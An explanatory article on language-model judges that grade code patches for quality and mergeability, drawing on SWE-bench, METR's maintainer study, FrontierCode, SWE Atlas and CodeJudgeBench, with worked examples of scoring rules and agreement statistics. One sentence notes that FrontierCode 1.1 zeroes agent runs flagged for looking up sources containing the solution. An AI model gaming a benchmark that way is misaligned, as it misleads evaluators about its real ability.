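# Language-model judges of code quality and mergeability in coding evaluations

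## Why passing tests is not enough, and what a model judge does

A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit a software project's files and run commands. Developers compare agents on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that are graded automatically. Most benchmarks grade with tests, which are small programs that run the edited code and check whether it behaves as intended. Tests take few resources to run and give repeatable results, but they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The people who run a software project also care whether the code is readable, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether accepting it will cause problems years later. A model judge is a language model that reads the code and grades it on these qualities, usually against a written list of requirements called a rubric.

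### How a coding benchmark grades a patch

A software project keeps its code in a repository. Users report bugs or ask for features by opening an issue, a short written description. Anyone who wants to solve the issue writes a patch (also called a diff), which lists the lines to add and remove, and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project's code, then merges the pull request, sends it back for changes or closes it.

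Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into *SWE-bench*, the benchmark that much later work builds on. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying the rest of each pull request, and discarded those where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has about 438,000 lines, and the reference solution (the patch the project merged) changes about 33 lines.

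An agent receives the issue and the repository from before the fix, and returns a patch. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, while the PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after. If a PASS_TO_PASS test fails, the patch has broken something else. A task counts as resolved if every test in both groups passes, and an agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

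One task comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The reported issue is that a function called kernS crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the hidden test checks that the function returns the right expression for that input. Any patch that produces the expression and breaks none of the existing tests gets full marks, even if it is two hundred lines of tangled code that could have been two clean lines.

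Tests can also be wrong about behaviour. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot read. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks to remove such cases, and released 500 of those that passed as SWE-bench Verified. But according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of these tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The company stopped reporting the score, partly because of these faults and partly because the models it examined had been trained on some of the solutions.

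Tests can also pass code that they should reject. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of a successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Human reviewers labeled 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks as having tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. Better tests would correct this, but the score still wouldn't measure readability or good design.

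### What a maintainer looks at

Projects often write down what their reviewers should check. *Contributing*, the guide for people submitting code to the scikit-learn library, requires two core developers to approve each pull request. A machine can answer some of its review questions, such as whether the tests pass and whether they cover every line. It also has reviewers check whether the code is easy to read, whether names follow the project's conventions, whether the change adds a dependency on another library, and whether existing users' programs will keep working. Tests cannot answer the first question on the list, "Do we want this in the library?"

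The same guide describes code review as "primarily about reducing risk in the project", by which it means avoiding later bug fixes and retractions. It also says that the line between an objective improvement and a subjective quibble is not always clear. This matters for automating review because two competent reviewers may draw the line in different places. Review is also iterative, so a contributor whose pull request is sent back can fix it and resubmit, whereas an agent on a benchmark normally gets a single attempt.

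### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a direct comparison of the two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These came from existing benchmark runs by four Anthropic models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Opus and 4.5 Sonnet) and OpenAI's GPT-5.

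The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, in a private copy of the repository restored to its state at the time of the issue. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%. METR did not tell them where each patch came from. They saw the same issue several times with different patches, which could have made them harsher or more lenient over time, but a regression of their decisions on review order showed no such drift.

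The most useful part of the design is the control group of 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged, in some cases years earlier. The maintainers reviewed these mixed in with the AI patches, blind and without the original discussion, and accepted 68% of them. On average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over final details, where taste matters most.

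METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human patches. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning it does half as well as patches known to have been acceptable. The test-based score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These two gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on roughly 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged.

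The adjustment is itself uncertain. With only 47 patches, a rough 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so a raw score of 34% could adjust to anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published error bars leave this out. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as the human ones. A maintainer might have approved an old patch because they recognised it from the project's history, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted AI scores too low. None of this closes the gap, but the 24-point estimate is less precise than its decimal place suggests.

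METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. That result is reassuring, but the sample is small, and it seems at odds with OpenAI's audit, which found faults in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If the tests reject good patches more often than the check suggests, maintainers would have accepted some of the patches METR counted as refused, and the true gap is somewhat narrower.

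The maintainers' reasons for refusing fell under three main headings:

- Code quality: the patch is verbose, say, or ignores the project's standards.
- Breaking other code: the patch deals with the issue and damages something elsewhere.
- Core functionality: the patch does not properly solve the problem in the issue.

Every patch in the main analysis had passed the tests, so refusals under the last two headings were for bugs that the tests missed. A judge that graded only style would therefore miss some of the maintainers' objections. The reasons for refusal varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also drew more complaints about core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic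 models.

The gap was 18.3 adjusted points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so differences between projects can't be separated from differences between reviewers. Strictness about final details doesn't fully explain the gap. When METR instead counted patches that were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, adjusted scores were still about half of the test scores.

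It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error is 5.5. Among only the models that led the field on release, the difference shrinks to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1. METR treats the trend as weak evidence. It is more confident about a related figure, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer acceptance.

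METR cautions that the study does not establish a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had no chance to revise after feedback, as a human contributor normally would, and better prompting might remove many of the complaints. The reviewers lacked the automated style checks and tests that usually run on a pull request, though they knew that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Reviewers also ignored missing tests, and the researchers removed leftover debugging files, both of which favoured the agents. The study covers part of one benchmark with a single agent set-up, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from late 2025, so later models may do better. Despite these limits, the study shows that test scores and maintainers' decisions measure different things, and that a high test score does not translate directly into a high rate of approval by maintainers.

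### One call to a model judge

Hiring maintainers to read every patch is slow and expensive, hence the interest in having a model do it. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a survey of model judges in software engineering, define a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs:

E(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F)

T is the type of evaluation, C the criteria, X the item or items to grade and R an optional reference, such as a known good solution. The outputs are a result Y, an explanation E and feedback F on how to improve the item, and the last two are optional. (The letter E does double duty in their notation, for the function and for the explanation.)

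Take the kernS bug again, and suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's patch changes only what the fix requires. The evaluator collects the text of the issue and the patch, perhaps with the surrounding source files and the reference solution. To these the evaluator adds an instruction: here is the criterion, here is what counts as meeting it, give your reasons and then answer yes or no. Software joins the pieces into one long prompt. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for testing judges themselves, writes this step as

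J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

where p is the programming task, r the response under evaluation, q the instruction to act as judge, and ⊕ whatever method of formatting glues them together. J is the verdict. The model generates a reply, typically some reasoning followed by an answer, and a short script picks the answer out. For a rubric with ten criteria the evaluator may repeat the call ten times or put all ten into one prompt, and then needs a rule for combining the answers into a score.

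In this plain form, the judge does not run any code. It has only the text in the prompt and what it learned in training. If a convention appears in neither, the verdict can reflect it only by luck. The model version, prompt, rubric, settings and supplied context make up the judge configuration. Changing any of these, including just the wording of the prompt, can change the score, so a score means little without the configuration.

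The evaluation type T is usually one of two forms. In pointwise judging, the model gives a single patch a score or a label. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two patches for the same task. Some judges also rank three or more patches at once. Mergeability, meaning whether a maintainer would accept a patch as it stands, is a pointwise question because the better of two patches may still be unacceptable. Benchmarks have begun to measure mergeability directly, including FrontierCode, which combines tests with model grading (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

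### Kappa, correlation and AUROC

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which the two agree, but this can be very misleading. If a maintainer accepts two of ten patches and rejects eight, a judge that rejects every patch will agree with the maintainer 80% of the time without distinguishing good patches from bad ones.

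Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, as given in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. For the judge that refuses everything, Pe is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the same as Po, so kappa is 0. Now take a judge that accepts two patches, one of which the maintainer also accepted. The two still agree on eight of the ten. But chance agreement is now 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

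When verdicts are scores instead of labels, researchers often report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. Kendall's, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs of items that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* notes that a Kendall correlation of 0.60 means that 80% of pairs agree and 20% do not. Suppose a maintainer gives four patches 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of ten, and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. All three correlations equal 1, but each of the judge's scores is five points higher, and with a pass mark of 5 the judge would accept four patches that the maintainer would refuse. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing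 rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using correlation as a substitute for a measure of agreement.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits cases where the judge gives a score and the human verdict is yes or no. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes it in medical terms as the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. For patches, it is the probability that a randomly chosen mergeable patch scores higher than a randomly chosen unmergeable one. Suppose a judge gives two mergeable patches 9 and 5, and two unmergeable ones 6 and 2. The mergeable patch scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (9 against 6, 9 against 2, 5 against 2), so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC does not depend on a pass mark, which makes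 it convenient for comparing judges, but it does not show where to set one.

### Standing in for the maintainer

The case for model judges begins with the difficulty of human evaluation. In their literature survey, He et al. cite a poll in which 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge. Models can read code, many have been trained on human preferences, and they do not tire. He et al. therefore envision judges, by 2030 and beyond, as "reliable, robust, and scalable human surrogates". These are reasons to expect a judge to work, but they are not measurements of how well one works. Of the 42 studies in the literature survey, 27 had a model evaluate generated code in some form and only five concerned patches.

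Maintainers accept only 68% of patches that their own projects once merged, so a judge cannot be expected to agree with them perfectly. Real merge decisions are more plentiful than specially commissioned reviews, but they are also noisy labels. Because of this concern, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the review history behind 11,048 closed agent pull requests. A fairer test is whether a model judge, given the same issue, patch and project, agrees with a maintainer about as well as a second maintainer would, and whether this holds over thousands of patches that no maintainer will read.

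## Deciding what to leave to tests and what to give the model

A maintainer who reviews a patch makes many separate judgements, and a model is the best available grader for only some of them. Running the compiler shows whether the project still builds and produces the same result every time, but no program of that kind can determine whether a new function has a sensible name. The first step in designing a judge-based score is therefore to list what "mergeable" includes, choose the most reliable check available for each item, and use the model judge only where no better check exists.

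### FrontierCode's six axes

The maintainers in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gave three main kinds of reason for refusing a patch. FrontierCode divides the matter more finely. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, released this benchmark in June 2026 with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each. Lu and colleagues split mergeability into six axes and match each with a kind of check:

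| Axis | Question | Check | The model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests must pass | None, or adapting the tests to the patch |
| Regression safety | Does everything else still work? | A command must succeed | None |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does the patch pass the project's build and style checks? | A command must succeed | None |
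| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the wanted behaviour? | Those tests must fail on the unfixed code | None |
| Scope | Does the patch touch only what it needs to? | Limits on files and size | Sometimes judges where the change falls or what kind it is |
| Code quality | Is the code readable, well designed and in keeping with the project? | A model reads the diff | The whole verdict |

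### Checks that run the code

The hidden tests work much like those in SWE-bench. A command check runs another program, such as a linter (which looks for style violations and common mistakes), and passes if that program reports success.

Ordinary tests can check more of mergeability than people usually use them for. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) puts more emphasis on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the program and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. A hidden test of the sibling part can check this without a model.

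Lu and colleagues grade the tests that an agent writes by running them on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail. They call this a reverse-classical check. The kernS bug, for example, makes a function crash on one particular input. If the agent adds a test for an input that never caused a crash, the test passes on the old code and would not have caught the bug, so it fails the check.

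However, requiring the agent's tests to fail on the old code is a weak check, because a test that always fails also passes it. When the task is to add a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there. The check is much stronger if the evaluator also runs the agent's tests on finished code and requires them to pass.

Hidden tests have the opposite weakness. When a task has many valid solutions, they can reject working code, like the scikit-learn test that required an exact warning message. FrontierCode addresses this with a tool called mutagent, in which a model reads the agent's patch and edits the tests, or sometimes the application code, so that superficial differences such as function names and error wording no longer matter. The software then runs the adapted tests as usual.

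The verdict still comes from running code, but it now also depends on the model's edits to the tests. If the model changes an expected result along with an expected name, a wrong patch can pass. Evaluators should record the edits and check that the adapted tests still reject patches known to be wrong.

### Limits on scope

Some scope limits can be checked without a model. These include lists of files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, and caps on the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files. Limits that concern meaning, or a small region such as the inside of a single function, are left to a model.

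Numerical limits are reliable but crude. A cap set just above the length of the reference solution would reject a sound patch that takes a few more lines, so the cap needs some slack. A looser cap can still catch an agent that reorganises half the module while fixing a two-line bug.

### Two patches with the same output

The best argument for having a model read the diff comes from a task in jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent must write a function, LOG_WARNING(), and send all the program's warnings through it. The function prints the prefix "warning:" and returns a stream to which the caller writes the rest of the message. Warnings must always appear on standard error, the output channel for diagnostics.

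Some warnings run over several lines. With invented text, the acceptable way to write one is:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n"
              << "Back up your files first.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote such warnings like this:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is risky.\n";
std::cerr << "Back up your files first.\n";
```

std::cerr is C++'s name for standard error, so the user sees the same text in both cases. The difference matters only if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING(), for example to write warnings to a file. The chained code would then send the whole message to the file, while the mixed code would send only the opening line there and leave the rest on the screen. One of the task's mandatory criteria requires the chained form, so Opus 4.8's patches fail.

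No test of the program's current output can enforce this rule, because the output is the same whether or not the patch follows it. A text search for std::cerr would catch this version of the mistake, but it would also flag legitimate uses and miss a patch that wrote to standard error another way. A model reading the diff can apply the rule to versions of the mistake that nobody anticipated.

Whether the mistake deserves outright rejection is debatable. A reviewer could point it out in one comment, and the contributor could fix it in a minute. But the purpose of the task is to route every warning through one function, and the mixed code leaves part of each long warning outside that function.

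### Blockers and the scoring rule

FrontierCode's task authors mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker and give it a weight. A blocker is something that would make the maintainer refuse the patch. Correctness belongs here, and so can performance or scope. Non-blockers cover qualities such as style and readability that would not necessarily stop a merge. The score of a patch is then

score = 0, if any blocker fails
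score = the total weight of the criteria passed, otherwise

with the weights here taken to add up to 1. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. They run each model five times and average the results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version also gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

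Suppose an agent fixes the kernS bug and also tidies up an unrelated file. An invented rubric might grade the patch as follows:

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | Yes | 0.30 | Pass |
| Existing tests pass | Yes | 0.15 | Pass |
| Linter reports no errors | Yes | 0.05 | Pass |
| No unrelated file changes | Yes | 0.20 | Fail |
| Agent's own test fails on the old code | No | 0.10 | Pass |
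| Patch reuses the project's existing helper | No | 0.10 | Pass |
| Names and comments are clear | No | 0.10 | Pass |

The patch passes criteria worth 0.80 but scores 0. A clumsier patch that leaves other files alone but fails all three non-blockers scores 0.70. That ordering makes sense if the goal is to judge what a maintainer would merge, since good naming does not make up for a reason to reject the patch. But the rule loses information, because a patch that needs one file reverted gets the same score as a patch that does nothing.

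### What a fallible blocker costs

A linter makes a safe blocker because its results are repeatable. A model judge makes mistakes, and under the zero rule each model-graded blocker is another chance to zero a good patch. Suppose a task has four such blockers, and the judge wrongly fails 5% of good patches on each. If the mistakes are independent, a good patch passes all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so about 19% of good patches score zero.

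If a judge wrongly fails a share e of good patches on each of k blockers, and its mistakes are independent, the share of good patches lost is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. To keep the loss below 5% with four blockers, the judge could wrongly fail no more than about 1.3% of good patches on each. Independence is a simplification. If all the mistakes fall on the same patches, perhaps because an unusual design confuses the judge, the loss is only e, so a 5% error rate on each blocker would lose 5% of good patches.

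Strong agents' scores fall the most, because only mergeable patches can lose credit this way and strong agents produce more of them. For example, if 60% of one agent's patches are mergeable and 10% of another's, wrongly failing 19% of the mergeable patches lowers the first agent's score by about 11 points and the second's by about 2. The measured gap is then about 41 points instead of 50.

The judge can also be too lenient and pass a patch with one serious flaw. A patch with several flaws is less likely to pass, because the judge would have to make that mistake on several blockers. Adding model-graded blockers therefore makes the score harsher overall. Cognition reports 43% more blocking criteria in FrontierCode 2.0. If that increase took a task from four model-graded blockers to six, the loss in the example would rise from 19% to 26%.

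### Must-have and unscored items in SWE Atlas

An evaluator can also ask the model for a verdict but not count it in the score. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, does this for some of its criteria. In its 284 tasks, agents answer questions about a codebase (124 tasks), write tests (90) or refactor code (70), reorganising it without changing what it does.

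On the test-writing tasks, the agent submits its tests with a list of them, and a model judge checks that the list is accurate. The software then runs a mutation check, in which the tests must pass on the working code and fail on a copy where the code under test does nothing. This resembles FrontierCode's reverse-classical check, except that there is no old bug to detect, so the task's author makes one. Requiring the tests to pass on the working code rules out tests that always fail.

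In one task, the function under test processes incoming mail for paperless-ngx, a document-management program. The broken copy of the function does nothing except return 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test using messages that the program had already seen, which checked that the function returned 0, made no calls and left two messages in the mailbox. The broken copy would pass this test too. The reference tests use cases with visible effects, such as a deletion that reduces the mailbox from three messages to one.

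The mutation check is coarse, since a test can fail when a whole function is missing but still pass when that function has a subtle bug. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore add a rubric of yes-or-no items for the judge to answer. For test writing, the only must-have items are those on whether the tests cover everything required. The judge also grades where the tests are placed in the codebase and whether they follow its conventions, but these results do not affect the score. For refactoring, must-haves include removing obsolete code and avoiding harmful patterns, while updating the documentation is unscored. An attempt passes only if it meets the executable checks and every must-have.

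Leaving an item unscored keeps the judge's mistakes on it out of the result. It may also make the score more lenient than a maintainer's review, since some maintainers would reject tests that are in the wrong place or don't use the project's helper functions.

On tests alone, every model would pass 60–80% of the refactoring tasks, but pass rates on the must-have rubric are roughly 15 to 40 points lower. For test writing, where the mutation check is more demanding, the gap is about 10 to 15 points. Some of this checking doesn't need a model. In a refactor of the load-testing tool k6, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left in a method called SetMain that it had been told to remove, which a text search could have detected.

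Raghavendra and colleagues compared three judges with human graders on 200 rubric gradings. Cohen's kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose as the judge. If yes and no were equally common, a kappa of 0.88 would mean 94% agreement. That is high for a single item, but errors add up when an attempt must pass every item on a long list. A judge that wrongly failed 6% of good work on each of ten independent items would reject 46% of good attempts. The true loss is probably smaller, because some disagreements will be human errors and a judge's mistakes tend to fall on the same attempts.

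Asking the same judge again would rarely help. When Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the rubric items, so most of its mistakes would recur. A different model is more useful as a second opinion. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, so they disagreed on some items, which a person could then review.

### How much to let the model decide

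*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) leaves very little of the grading to a model. Engineers from Toptal, a freelance network, wrote its 100 tasks. Only ten tasks have any model-graded criteria, and those criteria carry 0.85% of the total weight. The researchers kept the share below 10% because they were concerned about bias and reliability. As a result, readability and design count only as far as somebody can turn them into an executable check.

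They also reduce the penalty for a failed blocker. The score becomes the smaller of the weighted total and a cap, for example 0.60. Only a failed gate reduces the score to zero. A gate is a separate condition with no weight, such as a requirement that the agent leave the project's own tests untouched. Under these rules, the invented kernS patch, with its weighted total of 0.80, would score 0.60 if the limit on unrelated files were a blocker and 0 if it were a gate.

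Across 3,495 runs by seven models, blockers capped the scores of 7.8% and gates set 2.3% to zero. Without either rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would gain 3.7 points, the most of any model, and the ranking would stay the same. Partial credit helps separate weaker models. Four of the seven earned full credit on only 1.0–3.8% of their runs, but their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%. A cap also limits the damage when a judge wrongly fails a good patch. But an average score of 60% no longer means that 60% of the patches were mergeable, or even that any were.

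*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks from the data company Surge AI, uses a model grader to decide all 1,287 criteria. The grader reads the record of the agent's work, inspects and runs the code, and receives test results as evidence. It can therefore accept a valid solution that a faulty test rejects, but it may also excuse a real failure.

One of their cases shows what a model judge can add to tests. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built one, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had the feature, so the project would have ended up with two systems for the same job. The rubric rewards pointing to the existing feature and asking what the user needs.

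A single wrong verdict from the grader can fail a good attempt, because an attempt must meet every gating criterion for its task. There are 374 of these criteria, about six per task. In a trial on 293 verdicts, three candidate graders each agreed with a software engineer 85–86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did (85%). GPT-6 Sol, the grader that produces the published scores, was not one of the three. These agreement rates count harsh and lenient mistakes together, so they do not show how often a grader fails good work. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that an attempt met, and its mistakes were independent, even a perfect agent would pass a task with six criteria only about 74% of the time.

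Even if a model grader agrees with an engineer on each criterion as often as another engineer does, the final pass or fail may still depend heavily on who did the grading. Two engineers who agree on 85% of criteria would agree on all six only 38% of the time if their disagreements were independent.

### FrontierCode's 81% figure

It therefore matters how often FrontierCode's grading is wrong, but the launch post is unclear about this. Lu and colleagues first say that the benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. Later they say that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, and they define misclassifications to also include false negatives, which are correct solutions that the grader rejects. The two statements describe different quantities and different comparisons,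 so the same percentage is unlikely to fit both.

The baseline is also weak, given OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so an 81% improvement on it may still leave a substantial error rate. For example, if the baseline grader accepted 20% of wrong solutions, the improved one would accept about 4%.

Neither version of the claim includes a measure of how often the model judge agrees with a maintainer on the criteria it grades. Task authors try to trick their own rubrics with deliberately bad patches, but the launch post gives no agreement rate. The account of how Cognition built FrontierCode 2.0 doesn't give one either. It describes stricter audits of the prompts, reference solutions and criteria, and refers readers to the launch post for the grading methods. Epoch AI's description of version 1.1 explains the scoring but doesn't report the judge's accuracy.

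Cognition reports that in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project accepted, up from 60% in the original benchmark. Its audits often found edge cases that the accepted code had missed. The changes improve the reference solutions, but they may also set a higher standard than the projects apply. Cognition could check this by grading the accepted pull requests with the same rubrics and reporting how many score zero. METR did a similar check when it had maintainers review 47 patches that their projects had already merged.

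## Writing the rubric and choosing the form of the verdict

Once an evaluator has decided which parts of mergeability to leave to the model, two choices remain: what form its answer should take, and how to word the question. Four forms are common. For a patch that fixes the kernS bug, they might look like this:

| Form of verdict | Question to the judge | What it measures well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
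| One overall grade | How good is this patch, from 0 to 10? | The balance of many qualities | Gives no reason for the grade; scores bunch together |
| A scale for each quality | How readable is it, from 1 to 5? | Degrees of a quality | Many ties; each model uses the scale differently |
| Yes or no for each criterion | Does the patch leave unrelated files alone? | Definite requirements | Loses degrees; ignores whatever is not on the list |
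| A choice between two patches | Which of these two patches is better? | Small differences | Depends on order; gives no absolute level |

A rubric can combine scores with pass-or-fail verdicts. In FrontierCode, the judge scores the patch on each model-graded criterion, and the patch passes the criterion if the score reaches a threshold. The evaluator can change the threshold later without running the judge again, whereas a yes-or-no question leaves the passing standard to the judge.

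### Scales and bunched scores

A scale suits a quality that comes in degrees. In one dataset that *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-analyses, six volunteers rated 800 commit messages, the short notes that accompany changes to code. They gave each message one score from 0 to 4 for how well it described the change and another for how well it explained the reason for it. A message can do well on one and badly on the other, which a single overall grade would hide.

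Models often use only part of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier reports that models score towards the middle and avoid the extremes. A model may also tend to give one particular score, as *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found for one judge and the score 4. If the pass mark is also 4, many patches score exactly at the threshold, and a slight shift in the judge's scoring changes many verdicts.

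The range of the scoring scale also affects how closely a model's scores agree with people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The items came from six benchmarks, none of them specifically about code. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. These differences are modest, and the 0–10 scale did best on one of the six sets of items, which consisted of answers to open-ended questions.

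The same experiment shows how bunched scores can make a judge look better than it is. For the open-ended questions on the 0–5 scale, the average model score differed from the average human score by 8.5% of the scale. The error was larger (10.2%) for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the ICC was 0.91 on that task and only 0.52 on the open-ended questions. When most items deserve similar scores, a judge can stay close to the right number without telling good items from bad ones. Code quality is probably more like the open-ended questions, so a small average error is weak evidence that a judge can grade it.

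### Choosing between two patches

A pairwise judge doesn't need a scale, because it only compares two answers. *CodeJudgeBench* tests such judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, drawn from programming-contest problems. The tasks are writing code, repairing code and writing tests. The judges cannot run anything or declare a tie. The best of the 26 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 82% of the time on average across the three tasks. Models that do not reason at length before answering scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

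The researchers also had ten models score each solution separately from 1 to 5, and counted the higher score as the model's choice. This did much worse than pairwise judging, mainly because the two scores were equal in 37–60% of pairs. Qwen3-14B, for example, gave the correct solution the higher score in 45.5% of pairs, the incorrect one the higher score in 7.6%, and both the same score in the other 46.9%. They conclude that pairwise judging works better for code.

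The comparison is somewhat biased against separate scoring, though, because every pair has one right answer and so every tie counts as a failure. If ties were broken at random, Qwen3-14B would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 72–74% in pairwise judging, depending on which pairs are included. When it gave the two solutions different scores, the correct one scored higher 86% of the time. Other models lose more accuracy by scoring separately. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would reach only 45% with ties broken at random, compared with 67% in pairwise judging. The experiment also tested only judgments of correctness, which hardly need a five-point scale, and it did not try a yes-or-no verdict on single solutions.

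In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers affects the verdict. In *CodeJudgeBench*, accuracy changed by up to 14 percentage points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned towards the second answer on all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. The benchmark's main results average over both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

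Two patches can also be equally good, but pairwise judges rarely declare a tie. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open models pairs of texts that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, after rewriting one text in each pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The models were allowed to declare a tie but did so for only 2–7% of pairs. When they scored the texts separately, the two scores were equal for 85–93% of pairs. In a second experiment, rewriting the answer that a model had rejected reversed about 35% of pairwise choices but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

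Neither experiment was specifically about code, but the results fit with *CodeJudgeBench*. Direct comparison magnifies small differences, which helps if the difference is a bug but hurts if it is a matter of tone. The 9% figure may also make separate scoring look more reliable than it is. A judge may rarely change its preference because it ignores irrelevant features, but also because it notices very little and gives nearly everything the same score.

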